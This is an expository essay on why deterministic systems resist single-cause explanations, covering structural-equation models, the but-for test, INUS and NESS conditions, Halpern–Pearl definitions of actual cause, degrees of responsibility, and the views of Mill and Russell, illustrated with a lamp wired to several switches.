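# Why complex deterministic systems resist single-cause explanation

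## Deterministic systems, causes and a lamp with many switches

A causal explanation accounts for an outcome by citing what brought it about. Many everyday explanations cite one thing, such as the drought that caused a famine or the spark that caused a fire, even though a fire also needs fuel and oxygen. Ignorance and chance are not the only obstacles to identifying a single cause. Chance plays no part in a deterministic system, and a small one is simple enough to know completely, yet even there the question of what "the cause" was can go unanswered. Philosophers, epidemiologists, lawyers and computer scientists have studied why.

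### What determinism fixes

A system is deterministic if its present state and its rules uniquely fix its later states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* states the same idea for the whole world, roughly that given the way things are at one time, natural law fixes how they go from then on.

A savings account can serve as a simple example of a deterministic system. Suppose next month's balance equals this month's balance times 1.01, plus whatever the owner deposits. The balance is the state, the quantity through which the account's past affects its future. The deposit is an input, a value that comes from outside the system. The factor 1.01 is a parameter, a number in the rule that stays fixed while the system runs. A balance of 100 and a deposit of 20 always give 121.

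A system can obey exact laws and still be impossible for any calculator of finite power to predict. Many people have confused determinism with predictability since the French mathematician Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force and position in nature and could calculate the entire future. Determinism also differs from fate, the idea that an outcome will arrive whatever anyone does. In a deterministic system, the outcome can still depend on what people do. For example, a bank account ends up smaller if its owner deposits less.

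The definition also leaves out the word "cause", and philosophers of science mostly prefer it that way. In many physical theories, a complete description of today fixes yesterday as firmly as tomorrow. The savings account works this way too, since anyone can work back from 121 and the deposit of 20 to the earlier 100, but nobody would say that this month's balance caused last month's. Ordinary events also seldom have a tidy list of earlier events that guarantees them. In the encyclopedia's example, the start of a televised football game sends Ted to the fridge for a beer, unless an asteroid is about to hit the house, or the phone is about to ring with terrible news, and so on without end. Determinism guarantees that the whole earlier state fixed the outcome, but it doesn't single out any part of that state.

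### Equations with a direction

Talk of causes needs something that bare determinism lacks, namely a direction. The usual tool is a structural-equation model: a set of equations, each giving one variable as a function of the variables that directly determine it. The method goes back to the American biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates it with a gas grill, whose knob, gas level and flame each run from 0 (off) to 3 (high):

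- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

If the cook connects the gas, turns the knob to 3, presses the igniter and puts the meat on, the equations give a flame of 3 and well-done meat. These four settings are the inputs, or exogenous variables. As long as the equations contain no loops, the inputs determine everything else.

The direction of causation becomes clear when someone intervenes. Suppose the cook holds the flame at 1 by some means other than the gas. The modeller then replaces the equation for the flame with "Flame = 1" and leaves the other equations alone. The meat now comes out rare, while the gas level stays at 3, because changing the flame affects only what lies downstream of it. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, compare the equals sign in these equations to an assignment in a programming language,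 and they treat each equation as a separate mechanism that someone could alter without disturbing the rest. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, make the same point with a barometer. Low air pressure lowers the reading, but pushing the needle up doesn't change the air pressure.

A model also leaves out conditions that the modeller treats as background. The grill's flame needs oxygen, for example, but none of the equations include it because the modeller assumes there is always enough. Halpern and Pearl accept that, because the modeller has to choose which conditions to treat as variables, a causal claim can hold in one model of a situation and fail in a closely related one.

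### Three things people mean by a causal claim

*Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) describes a person who breaks a hip after falling on an icy path. A head injury many years earlier had damaged the person's sense of balance and contributed to the fall. The shoes, the missing handrail, a strong wind and the person's weight may also have contributed. People say at least three different things about such a case.

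"All these conditions together produced the fracture" gives the total cause, meaning all the factors that were jointly sufficient for the outcome. "The old head injury was a cause" names one contributor and allows for others. "The ice was the cause" singles out one contributor and treats the rest as mere conditions, which philosophers call causal selection.

A total cause can include irrelevant conditions. If the colour of the person's coat is added to the list, the list still suffices. Removing all the redundant conditions leaves a minimal sufficient set, which guarantees the outcome but would no longer do so if any member were dropped. Rothman and Greenland call such a set a "sufficient cause" and its members "component causes". The same kind of outcome may have several of these sets. For example, many hip fractures happen without any ice.

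Calling something a cause is a more modest claim than calling it the cause. The philosopher David Lewis's *Causation* (1973) notes that even theories based on regular succession allow a cause to be one indispensable part of the situation that precedes the effect. A factor that helped bring about a particular outcome is usually called an actual cause, but even this label can be hard to apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) describes a room with two bulbs and a switch that sends power to one or the other. Filipa moves the switch from left to right, Phoebe turns on the power, and the right-hand bulb lights the room. Phoebe's act was plainly a cause of the room being lit. Filipa's act determined which bulb lit it, but the room would have been just as bright without her, and many people hesitate to call her act a cause of the light.

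Many factors can each be a cause of an event, but only one can be "the cause". A doctor who names the head injury and a lawyer who names the missing handrail may therefore agree on the total cause and on every contributor, and still contradict each other. Rothman and Greenland use a light switch to explain how people come to favour one factor. When someone flips the switch and the light comes on at once, the switch looks like the unique cause because it is usually the last thing to act. The wiring, the power supply and the bulb contributed as much, but they were already in place and drew no attention until the bulb burned out. Philosophers disagree on whether such choices ever have a better basis than that; John Stuart Mill and Lewis both thought they do not.

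### One event and a kind of event

Philosophers distinguish token causation, which concerns a single occurrence ("the ice caused this fracture"), from type causation, which concerns a kind of occurrence ("icy paths cause fractures"). Either can hold without the other. If a golfer's ball hits a tree and rebounds into the hole, hitting the tree caused that hole-in-one, but hitting trees does not cause holes-in-one. Conversely, the philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out that drinking a quart of plutonium causes death, although nobody has ever drunk one.

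A related distinction is between a variable that influences an outcome and the cause of a particular event. "How much I water my plant influences how tall it grows" is about a range of possible waterings and doesn't identify what made this plant tall. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal models, Suzy throws a rock and breaks a window while Billy keeps his rock in his hand. The equation for the window has to include Billy, because his rock would also have broken it if he had thrown it, but nobody concludes that his standing there with a rock broke the window.

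Halpern and Pearl distinguish the forward-looking question of whether changing one variable could change another from the backward-looking question of whether one variable's value was an actual cause of another's in a particular episode. They remark that many of the difficulties vanish when the question is only about variables. The difficulties return with the backward-looking question, even when every equation is known.

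### The lamp

A lamp wired to *n* switches is a simple deterministic system. Each switch is either up (1) or down (0). A fixed rule *f* assigns lit (1) or dark (0) to every combination of positions, so the model has a single equation, Y = *f*(X₁, …, Xₙ). The switch positions are the inputs and the wiring is the parameter. The bulb, cable and power supply are background conditions, assumed always to work. The lamp has no memory, so the switch positions at any moment determine whether it is lit at that moment.

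Four wirings cover most of what can go wrong with a search for the cause.

- OR: the lamp is lit if any switch is up, so Y is the largest of the inputs. The interior light of a car works like this when any open door turns it on.
- AND: the lamp is lit only if all switches are up, so Y is the smallest of the inputs.
- Parity: the lamp is lit if an odd number of switches are up, so Y is the remainder when the sum of the inputs is divided by 2. A staircase light with a switch on every floor follows this rule, or its mirror image.
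- Majority: the lamp is lit if more than half the switches are up, so Y = 1 exactly when the sum of the inputs exceeds *n*/2.

With three switches there are eight possible settings.

| Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Switch 3 | OR | AND | Parity | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | dark | dark | dark | dark |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | lit | dark | lit | dark |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | lit | dark | lit | dark |
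| 0 | 0 | 1 | lit | dark | lit | dark |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | lit | dark | dark | lit |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | lit | dark | dark | lit |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | lit | dark | dark | lit |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | lit | lit | lit | lit |

The minimal sufficient sets for light depend on the wiring. Under OR, any one switch being up is enough. Under AND, all three must be up, and under majority, any two are enough. Under parity, moving any switch always reverses the light, so a set that guarantees light must include the position of every switch. When only switch 1 is up, the light is guaranteed as much by switches 2 and 3 being down as by switch 1 being up.

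### Why "which switch caused the light?" may have no answer

Sometimes the cause is easy to identify. If the switches have OR wiring and only switch 1 is up, few people would dispute that switch 1 caused the lamp to light.

When all three switches are up, the lamp is lit under every wiring. Each of the four rules treats the switches alike, and here their positions are the same too, so whatever follows from the wiring and positions about one switch also follows about the other two. Either each switch was a cause of the light or none was. No switch can therefore have been *the* cause on the basis of the wiring and positions, and there is nothing more to know about how the lamp works.

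One way to pick a single cause is to ask which switch went up last. Under AND, if switches 1 and 2 were already up and somebody then raised switch 3, most people will name switch 3. That is a fair answer to why the lamp came on just then, because it uses the moment before as the baseline, the case to which the actual one is compared. But someone who walks in an hour later and asks why the lamp is lit has no special reason to care about the order, and the lamp still depends equally on all three switches. Under OR, the last switch to go up changed nothing, because the lamp was already lit.

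Whether a switch counts as a cause can depend on the baseline. *Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models* (Miao, 2023) considers two assassins who fire at once when one bullet is enough to kill, which is the OR wiring with two switches. Two correct comparisons lead to different conclusions. Both shots caused the death if the baseline is that nobody fires, but the first shot did not cause it if the baseline is that only the first assassin holds back, since the victim dies anyway.

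The puzzle is easy to confuse with two more familiar ones. The first is ignorance of the mechanism. Rothman and Greenland note that for most diseases, most, and sometimes all, of the components of a sufficient cause are unknown. Further research can fill in that list, but the lamp's list is already complete. The second is the confusion of correlation with causation. Ice cream sales and drownings rise together although neither causes the other, and a barometer falls before a storm without causing it. In such cases we may not know whether one thing affects the other at all, or in which direction, and an experiment can settle the question. For the lamp, the eight rows of the table already record the result of every possible experiment on the switches.

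Miao lists the lamp's advantages: people can operate the switches to control the light, nothing is random, the rule is fully known, and the inputs and output are clear. Miao also doubts that complex systems have a fixed set of actual causes. Others have kept looking for a definition that would identify such a set, but the encyclopedia's entry on causal models reports that no analysis so far matches people's intuitions in every case.

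*Unraveling Causality*, a review of methods in epidemiology, separates "what if?" questions from "why does it happen?" questions. We can use the table to answer every "what if?" question about the lamp, including what would happen if somebody lowered switch 2. We still need a way to get from those answers to a conclusion about why the lamp is lit now.

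## The counterfactual test: would the outcome have happened without it?

The most familiar way to identify a cause is to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. If the lamp would be dark with switch 2 down, then switch 2 being up is a cause of the light. Lawyers call this the but-for test, because the outcome would not have occurred but for the factor. Much of the modern theory of actual causation is an attempt to fix problems with this test.

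### The test stated exactly

Lewis gave the test its best-known philosophical form in 1973. For two distinct events c and e that both happened, e causally depends on c if e would not have happened without c. Lewis took this to mean that e does not happen in the possible worlds most like ours where c does not happen, a possible world being a complete way things might have gone. These worlds share our past almost up to the moment of c, so the storm would still have come if the barometer had not fallen.

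For Lewis, c is a cause of e if a chain of dependence connects them, so that some event d depends on c, another event depends on d, and so on until e. In a long chain, c can therefore be a cause of e even if e doesn't depend directly on c.

A structural-equation model can do the same job without possible worlds. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, defines a but-for cause with the equations alone. In a given situation, X = x is a but-for cause of Y = y if two things hold:

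- X = x and Y = y are both true in that situation.
- X has some other value x′ such that Y would not equal y if someone set X to x′ and left every other equation alone.

The counterfactual test compares two runs of the model. In the first run of the gas grill model, the knob is at 3 and the meat comes out well done. In the second, the knob is at 0, everything else is the same, and the meat stays raw. The knob's setting was therefore a but-for cause of the well-done meat.

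### The lamp with every switch up

Suppose all *n* switches are up and the lamp is lit. Under AND, lowering any one switch turns the lamp off, so every switch passes the test. Under parity, *n* must be odd for the lamp to be lit. Lowering any one switch leaves an even number up and turns the lamp off, so every switch passes again.

Under OR, lowering one switch changes nothing as long as there is another, and no switch passes. Majority wiring gives the same result with three or more switches, because *n* − 1 switches are still more than half. (With two switches, "more than half" means both, and majority is the same as AND.)

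The switch positions and the light are the same in all four cases, yet the test yields *n* causes under two wirings and none under the other two, never exactly one. A switch can also stop counting as a cause when its own position hasn't changed. With three switches under majority wiring and only 1 and 2 up, both are but-for causes of the light. If switch 3 is then raised, the light stays on, but neither 1 nor 2 is a but-for cause any longer.

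### Too many causes

When a match starts a fire, both the match and the oxygen pass the counterfactual test, like two switches joined by AND, because there would have been no fire if either had been missing. The dry wood passes too, and so does the shop that sold the matches. Each made a difference, so the test gives a defensible list of contributors. But that list is little help to someone who wants to know the cause of the fire, and why people name the match and not the oxygen needs a separate explanation.

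Counting things that did not happen makes the list even longer. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anna fails to water her plant and it dies. The plant would have lived if she had watered it, but also if the neighbour or the mayor had. Some philosophers avoid this problem by denying that absences cause anything. This denial is hard to apply to the staircase light, where "up" and "down" are only labels and a switch being down can matter as much as a switch being up.

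The test's result also depends on how we describe the outcome. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, discusses a case from Halpern and Pearl in which heavy rain falls in April, electrical storms follow in May and June, and the forest burns in June. Without the rain, it would have burned in May. The rain is therefore a but-for cause of the forest burning in June, but not of the forest burning at some point. If we describe an outcome in enough detail, almost everything that happened before it becomes a but-for cause.

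### Too few causes

More seriously, the test can also reject real causes. Suppose an arsonist drops a lit match in a dry forest just as lightning strikes, and either alone would have burned the forest down. This is called overdetermination, and the OR lamp with two switches up is another example. The forest would still have burned without the match or without the lightning, so neither passes the test, although nothing else started the fire.

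Preemption is harder because only one of the factors causes the outcome. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's rock, aimed just as well, would have shattered it a moment later. Almost everyone says that Suzy's throw broke the bottle and Billy's did not, but neither throw passes the but-for test.

Lewis's chains solve some cases of preemption. Christopher Hitchcock describes an assassin in training who shoots the victim while a supervisor stands ready to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. The victim would have died even if the trainee had not fired. But the bullet's flight depended on the trainee's shot, and the death depended on the bullet's flight, since by then the supervisor had held her fire. So a chain leads from the shot to the death. Philosophers call this early preemption, because the trainee's shot kept the backup process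 from starting.

The rocks are a case of late preemption. If Suzy's rock had vanished in mid-air, Billy's would still have shattered the bottle. The shattering therefore doesn't depend on Suzy's rock at any point before impact, so no chain of dependence connects her throw to the shattering.

### Starting from sufficient sets

In 1965 the philosopher J. L. Mackie started instead from conditions that guarantee an outcome. He argued that a cause is typically an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a condition that is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient*, or an INUS condition for short. Under OR, for example, a working bulb, a power supply and switch 1 being up together guarantee light. Switch 1 being up is an INUS condition of the light because it is not enough by itself, the bulb and power supply do not guarantee light without it, and other sets of conditions would also produce light.

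That alone does not show that switch 1 lit the lamp today, since the switch may be down. Mackie therefore added that the factor and the rest of its set must have been present on the occasion, and that no sufficient set lacking the factor was also present. The last requirement causes trouble with overdetermination again. If all switches are up under OR, switch 2 completes a sufficient set without switch 1, so by Mackie's test switch 1 did not cause the light, and neither did any other switch. The test does better with the rocks if we list the conditions in each set carefully. Billy's throw breaks the bottle only if the bottle is still whole when his rock arrives. It wasn't, so his set was incomplete and Suzy's was the only complete one.

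In the 1980s the legal scholar Richard Wright developed an idea from H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's 1959 book on causation in the law into the NESS test, which counts a factor as a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set. The set must consist of conditions that actually held, and it must no longer be sufficient without the factor. Wright dropped the requirement that no other sufficient set be present.

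The NESS test handles overdetermination. With all three switches up, each switch belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set under each of the four wirings, so each is a NESS cause.

Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, puts Wright's test into structural equations. Each equation stands for the causal laws that determine one variable, and a NESS cause is linked to its effect by a chain of steps, each of which passes the test. For the rocks, the model needs to record which rock hits:

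- Suzy hits = Suzy throws
- Billy hits = Billy throws, and Suzy does not hit
- Bottle shatters = Suzy hits, or Billy hits

Suzy's throw is sufficient for her rock to hit the bottle, and that hit is sufficient for the bottle to shatter, so her throw is a cause. Her hit alone ensures that Billy's rock does not hit an intact bottle, so his throw plays no part in bringing that about. No causal path therefore runs from his throw to the shattering, which is the result we want.

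Chaining causes together can also give implausible results. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking caused the survival, so by the NESS test the boulder caused the hiker to survive. Similarly, if Suzy doesn't throw her rock and Billy breaks the bottle with his, her not throwing counts as a cause of the broken bottle because it allowed Billy's rock to hit.

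To fix this, Beckers adds a but-for condition requiring that the alternative to the supposed cause not bring about the same outcome along the same route or a shortcut of it. If no boulder had fallen, the hiker would have survived without needing to duck. That is a shortcut, so the boulder is not a cause of the survival. If Suzy had thrown, her hit would have broken the bottle without Billy's, so her restraint is not a cause either. If the trainee assassin had not fired, the supervisor would have killed the victim. This route is a detour rather than a shortcut, so the trainee's shot remains a cause.

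### Halpern and Pearl's definition

Halpern and Pearl kept the but-for test and changed the background against which we run it. Their thought was that Suzy's throw matters because the bottle's fate would depend on it if Billy were out of the way. In their definition of 2001, a factor is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets these clauses:

- Actuality (AC1): the factor and the outcome both occurred.
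- Necessity (AC2(a)): we can split the model's variables into an active group, which contains the factor, and a background group. For some setting of the background and some other value of the factor, the outcome does not occur.
- Sufficiency (AC2(b)): if we keep that background setting but return the factor to its actual value, the outcome does occur. It must still occur if we also put any of the active variables back to their actual values.
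- Minimality (AC3): no smaller part of the factor will do. Otherwise "dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing" would be a cause of a fire.

When all three switches are up under OR, we can treat switches 2 and 3 as background conditions and lower them. The light then depends on switch 1, so switch 1 is a cause, and the same argument makes the others causes too.

In the rock-throwing model that records the hits, Suzy's throw is a cause because, if Billy does not throw, the bottle breaks when she throws and survives when she doesn't. Billy's throw likewise passes the necessity clause if Suzy does not throw. But it fails the sufficiency clause, because "Billy hits" belongs to the active group and can be held at its actual value, "no". If Suzy doesn't throw, and Billy throws but misses, the bottle stays whole.

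Mark Hopkins and Pearl soon found a counterexample to the definition. A prisoner dies if B fires a gun that A has loaded, or if C loads and fires his own gun. A loads B's gun but B never fires it, and C kills the prisoner. The 2001 definition counts A's loading the gun as a cause of the death, because it would have mattered if B had shot and C had not. In 2005 Halpern and Pearl therefore tightened the sufficiency clause to require that the outcome still occur when only some of the background changes are made. If C doesn't fire and B still doesn't either, the prisoner lives, so A's loading the gun is no longer a cause.

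### The 2015 modification

Halpern later proposed a simpler rule. When people explain why Suzy broke the bottle, they point to what happened, which is that her rock hit and Billy's didn't. The background should therefore contain only things that happened. Under the modified necessity clause, we can freeze any variables at their actual values, but we can't set them to other values. With those variables frozen, some other value of the factor must prevent the outcome. A separate sufficiency clause is no longer needed, because the outcome occurs automatically when the background and the factor both have their actual values.

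If we hold fixed that Billy's rock doesn't hit, the bottle survives when Suzy doesn't throw, so her throw is a cause. No fact we can hold fixed makes the shattering depend on Billy's throw, because Suzy's rock hits whatever he does. In the prisoner story, no such fact makes the death depend on A's loading the gun.

The modified definition also correctly handles an example from the philosopher Brad Weslake that the earlier versions get wrong. A lamp has three switches, each with positions −1, 0 and 1, and it lights if at least two switches are in the same position. Switch A is at 1 and switches B and C are at −1, so B and C light the lamp. The 2001 and 2005 definitions also count A's position as a cause, because it would have mattered if B had been at 1. The modified definition does not let us move B, so A's position is not a cause.

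The result is different for overdetermination. With all three switches up under OR, no single switch is a cause, because the light stays on if one switch is flipped while the others are held in place. All three must be flipped to turn it off, so the set of three is the cause and each switch is only part of it. Under majority, flipping any two turns the light off, so each pair is a cause. Under AND and parity, each switch is a cause alone. Halpern considers it an advantage that the definition distinguishes the AND case from the OR case, which earlier versions could not do. A drawback is that an arsonist whose match was enough to burn the forest becomes only part of a cause of the fire.

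### An 11–0 vote

Eleven people vote, and candidate B beats candidate G 11–0. If any one voter had switched, B would still have won 10–1, so no single voter is a but-for cause. Chockler and Halpern note that people call the cause in such a case somewhat "diffuse".

Under the modified definition, we look for the smallest changes in votes that would have made B lose. If five votes move, B still wins 6–5, but if six move, B loses 5–6. Holding the other votes at their actual values makes no difference, since they would not have changed anyway. Every set of six voters therefore meets the necessity clause, and no set of five does, so every set of six is minimal. Each of these 462 sets is a cause of B's victory, and each voter belongs to many of them but is not a cause alone.

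The 2001 and 2005 definitions allow changes to the background, so to test one voter we can imagine five of the others switching to G. The vote is then 6–5, and the voter being tested decides it. The same is true of every voter, so each of the eleven is individually a cause.

The table gives the results for three switches that are all up, the 11–0 vote, and the two throws in the model that records the hits.

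| Test | AND | OR | Majority | 11–0 vote | Suzy | Billy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for | each switch | none | none | none | no | no |
| Mackie's conditions | each switch | none | none | none | yes | no |
| NESS | each switch | each switch | each switch | each voter | yes | no |
| Halpern and Pearl, 2001 and 2005 | each switch | each switch | each switch | each voter | yes | no |
| Halpern, 2015 | each switch | all three together | each pair | each set of six | yes | no |

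A voter in a 6–5 election seems to matter more than one in an 11–0 landslide, but calling both causes misses this difference. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure it using the 2001 definition. A factor that is not a cause has degree of responsibility 0. A cause has degree 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other variables that must change before the outcome depends on it. At 11–0, five other votes must change, so each voter's degree is 1/6. At 6–5, no other vote needs to change, so each of B's voters has degree 1, while G's voters have 0. At 1001–0, each voter's degree falls to 1/501. On the three-switch lamp with all switches up, each switch has degree 1 under AND, 1/2 under majority and 1/3 under OR.

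Degrees of responsibility need not sum to 1. Six voters with degree 1 add up to 6, and eleven with degree 1/6 add up to 11/6. The measure also ignores the size of each change. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) discusses voters who control blocks of votes and may split them. If one voter's 1,000 votes decide the result, another voter with a single vote still gets degree 1/2, because one change, splitting the 1,000 evenly, would make the single vote decisive. Even so, *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) reports that the measure matches, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility.

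Degree of responsibility applies when the facts are known. For cases where the facts are uncertain, Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility the agent should have expected before acting. Ten marksmen fire at a prisoner without knowing which of their rifles holds the only live bullet. The marksman with the bullet has responsibility 1 and the other nine have 0. If each marksman thinks every rifle is equally likely to hold the live bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

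### Results that depend on the model

The rock example distinguishes Suzy's role from Billy's only because the model includes variables for the two hits. In a model with just the throws and the bottle, their roles are identical, and the example becomes ordinary overdetermination. Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1/2 in this smaller model and 1 in the larger one. If we then rule out the scenario in which Billy throws, Suzy doesn't, and Billy misses, her responsibility in the larger model goes back to 1/2.

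We can defend the extra variables there, because a camera could record whose rock hit the bottle. The forest fire is more troubling, because adding variables changes what counts as a cause even though the forest still burns under exactly the same combinations of match and lightning. In the plain model of the overdetermined fire, the modified definition makes the match and the lightning jointly the cause. Halpern then adds three variables, for a fire due to the lightning only, to the match only, and to both, which makes the match and the lightning each a cause. If the modeller adds only the variable for "match only", the lightning is a cause and the match isn't even part of one.

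Halpern considers this a feature. Including a variable for how the fire started indicates that the modeller cares how it started. This is a reasonable account of how people use models, but it implies that the equations linking inputs to outcome do not determine what the causes were.

Whether something counts as a cause can also depend on which alternatives the model includes. Halpern takes an example from Jonathan Livengood, in which A beats B by 17 votes to 2. Under the 2001 and 2005 definitions, B's two voters are not causes of A's victory. If the model includes a third candidate, for whom nobody votes, they become causes, because if eight of A's voters had switched to that candidate, a single B voter could have forced a tie by doing the same. The modified definition avoids this result but has a similar problem in other cases. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in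 Formal Theories of Causality*, describes two poisoners. Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose and Julie gives him a whole one. If Julie could have given nothing, a half or a whole, the modified definition makes her the only cause. If her only alternative was a half dose, Jane becomes part of the cause. Dyrkolbotn sees no reason why Jane's role should depend on what Julie might have done, and proposes treating causes as contributions, so that Jane counts in both cases.

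Two situations can have the same equations but call for different answers about what caused the outcome. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee, but the assassin has decided not to poison it. The victim survives if there is antidote or no poison, so the equations match those of the OR lamp with both switches up. Yet people who readily call the match and the lightning causes of the fire resist calling the antidote a cause of the survival. Halpern (2008) concluded in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* that causality must involve more than structural equations, and added a ranking of situations by how normal they are. A dependence then no longer counts if it appears only in a situation less normal than the actual one, such as one with poison in the coffee.

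Appeals to normality also face counterexamples. The philosophers Holger Andreas and Mario Günther use a related condition, which is roughly that we may set aside a backup only if it departs from the norm. A supervisor's plan to shoot someone violates a moral norm, so we may set it aside and conclude that the trainee assassin caused the death. Beckers (2026), in *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, replies with a trainee surgeon who saves a patient while a supervisor stands ready to operate. The structure is the same, but the norms require the supervisor to be ready, so under Andreas and Günther's condition the trainee surgeon did not cause the patient to live.

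### Hard cases and rival definitions

Anything that passes the but-for test is a cause under all three versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition. The versions differ from one another, and from rival definitions, in cases where the test fails.

- A major and a sergeant both shout "Charge!" and the corporal charges. The corporal obeys the major whenever the major gives an order. Most people say that the sergeant's shout was not a cause. The modified definition agrees, while under the 2001 and 2005 versions it was one.
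- A gang leader shoots someone and orders the gang to shoot too. They always obey, and any one shot would have killed. Under the modified definition only the leader is a cause, because if the leader had not acted nobody would have fired. The philosophers Ian Rosenberg and Clark Glymour call this morally intolerable.
- Five people on a ranch vote on whether to go on a round-up. If the first two agree, their choice wins. If the last four agree against the first, the first decides. Otherwise the majority rules. The first two vote to go and the other three vote to stay, so they go. Under the modified definition the first voter is a cause and the other four are all parts of causes, including the three who voted to stay.

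Halpern handles the ranch example by adding variables that record which of the three rules took effect, after which only the first two voters are causes. Beckers's 2021 paper combines six ways of understanding "sufficient" with two of understanding "necessary", which yields twelve versions of the idea behind the NESS test. One is equivalent to Halpern's modified definition. The version Beckers recommends also counts only the first two voters on the ranch as causes, but it needs only the votes to do so. It counts every gang member, along with the leader, as a cause, but not the sergeant.

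Counting intuitions is an unreliable way to settle such contests, because researchers change their minds about the cases. Beckers and Joost Vennekens once argued, against nearly universal opinion, that the trainee assassin's shot was not a cause of the death. By 2020 Beckers regarded that result as a defect to repair. Beckers finds a similar shift in the work of Andreas and Günther, who published seven definitions in seven papers and changed their account of what distinguishes the assassin from a railway switch that sends a train down one of two tracks leading to the same place. Beckers also proves that their latest definition, which they present as an alternative to counterfactual theories, is equivalent to one of their earlier definitions based on sufficient sets and to a counterfactual definition. At least in that framework, the rival schools are therefore closer than their members suggest.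 But Halpern admits that he knows no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and would settle for showing that a definition is useful.

Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, starts from the idea that causal claims are useful because they help people learn and communicate the structure of a system. Someone who has experimented on a system will adopt the simplest model that fits the results, but cannot be certain that every link in it is real, so models with fewer links are also worth considering. Once a link is removed, the equation no longer fully determines the outcome and must allow every result the missing variable could have produced. A factor is an actual cause if, in some such simplified model, the outcome *might* have been different had the factor been different.

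If we remove the link from Billy's hit to the bottle, for example, the bottle still shatters when Suzy's rock hits it, but may or may not shatter when her rock doesn't. If Suzy had not thrown, the bottle might have survived, so her throw is a cause. The rules allow us to remove only the links on Billy's own path, and without them his throw no longer leads to the bottle.

Beckers still checks the results against the standard examples, so intuitions still matter. The motivation is also weaker for the lamp, where nobody doubts any of the links. But the definition gives a clear result for the 11–0 vote. If we remove the links from any five voters to the outcome, the remaining six votes still guarantee B's victory, but B might have lost if one of those six had gone to G. Any voter can be among the six, so all eleven votes are causes.

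## How one cause is picked out from many

People say that a match caused a fire and almost never name the oxygen, though the fire needed both. A better definition of "actual cause" doesn't explain this choice, because any definition that accepts but-for causes counts both. Philosophers have disagreed since the nineteenth century about whether anything in the facts supports that choice.

### Mill: the cause is the whole set of conditions

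In *A System of Logic*, Mill argues that nothing singles out one cause of an event from the many. His example is a man who eats a particular dish and dies.

1. A single earlier fact hardly ever guarantees an effect. Other people eat the same dish and live.
2. Some combination of facts does guarantee it. Here it might be the dish, the man's constitution, his state of health and even the weather.
3. Every member of that combination was equally indispensable to the death.
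4. The dish seems special because eating it was an event and came last, while the other conditions were states that had already lasted some time. Coming last doesn't give it a closer relation to the death.
5. The real cause is therefore the whole combination, and we have no right, philosophically speaking, to give the name to one member and withhold it from the rest.

Mill adds that people choose causes inconsistently, and he calls their way of choosing "capricious". They often name the last event before the effect, as when a man's foot slips on a ladder and he falls to his death. But when asked why a stone sank in a pond, they may say that the earth attracts it, that it was close enough to the earth for the attraction to take effect, or that it is denser than water, and all three answers sound correct. They say that an army was surprised because the sentinel was off his post, although his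 absence didn't create the enemy. If a chairman's casting vote passes a law, people who want to stress his responsibility call him the cause of its effects, although his vote contributed no more than any other vote in favour.

The third premise is true of the AND lamp but not of the OR lamp, where no switch is indispensable if two are up. This barely weakens Mill's argument, since the switches still have equal status. The step from the third premise to the conclusion is weaker, because conditions can be equally indispensable and still differ in other ways. Oxygen is present almost everywhere and lit matches are rare, so fires correlate far more closely with lit matches than with oxygen. Mill needs a reason to ignore such differences.

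In a footnote, Mill concedes a reviewer's point that nobody would call a poisoned man's bodily organs the cause of his death. He says this is only because every listener already knows that people have organs. If Faust and Mephistopheles drank the same poison, one could say that Faust died because he had a body, while Mephistopheles survived because he was a spirit. On this account, speakers name the condition that the listener may need to hear about. That is a sensible rule, so Mill's own explanation makes the practice look less capricious than he claimed.

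### Russell: exact science does without causes

Mill's remedy was to enlarge the cause until it guaranteed the effect. In *On the Notion of Cause, with Applications to the Free-Will Problem* (1912), Bertrand Russell argued that the enlarged cause is useless. He starts from the maxim "same cause, same effect", which is informative only if the cause can happen more than once, such as putting a penny in a ticket machine. But some time passes between the penny and the ticket, and an earthquake might wreck the machine in the meantime. To make the ticket certain, we have to add to the cause that there is no earthquake, and then that nothing else nearby interferes. The more we add, the less likely the same cause is to occur again, so it's very hard for a cause to be both sufficient and repeatable.

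Russell called the law of causality "a relic of a bygone age" and held that advanced sciences have no need of causes. Astronomers use differential equations to describe bodies that attract one another. The equations relate the bodies' positions at each instant to their accelerations, and Russell wrote that in such cases "there is merely a formula". Anyone who knows the configuration of the solar system at two times can in theory calculate it at any other time, earlier or later. Many pairs of dates would serve equally well, including two in the next century, and nothing in the equations makes the configurations on one pair of dates the cause of the rest.

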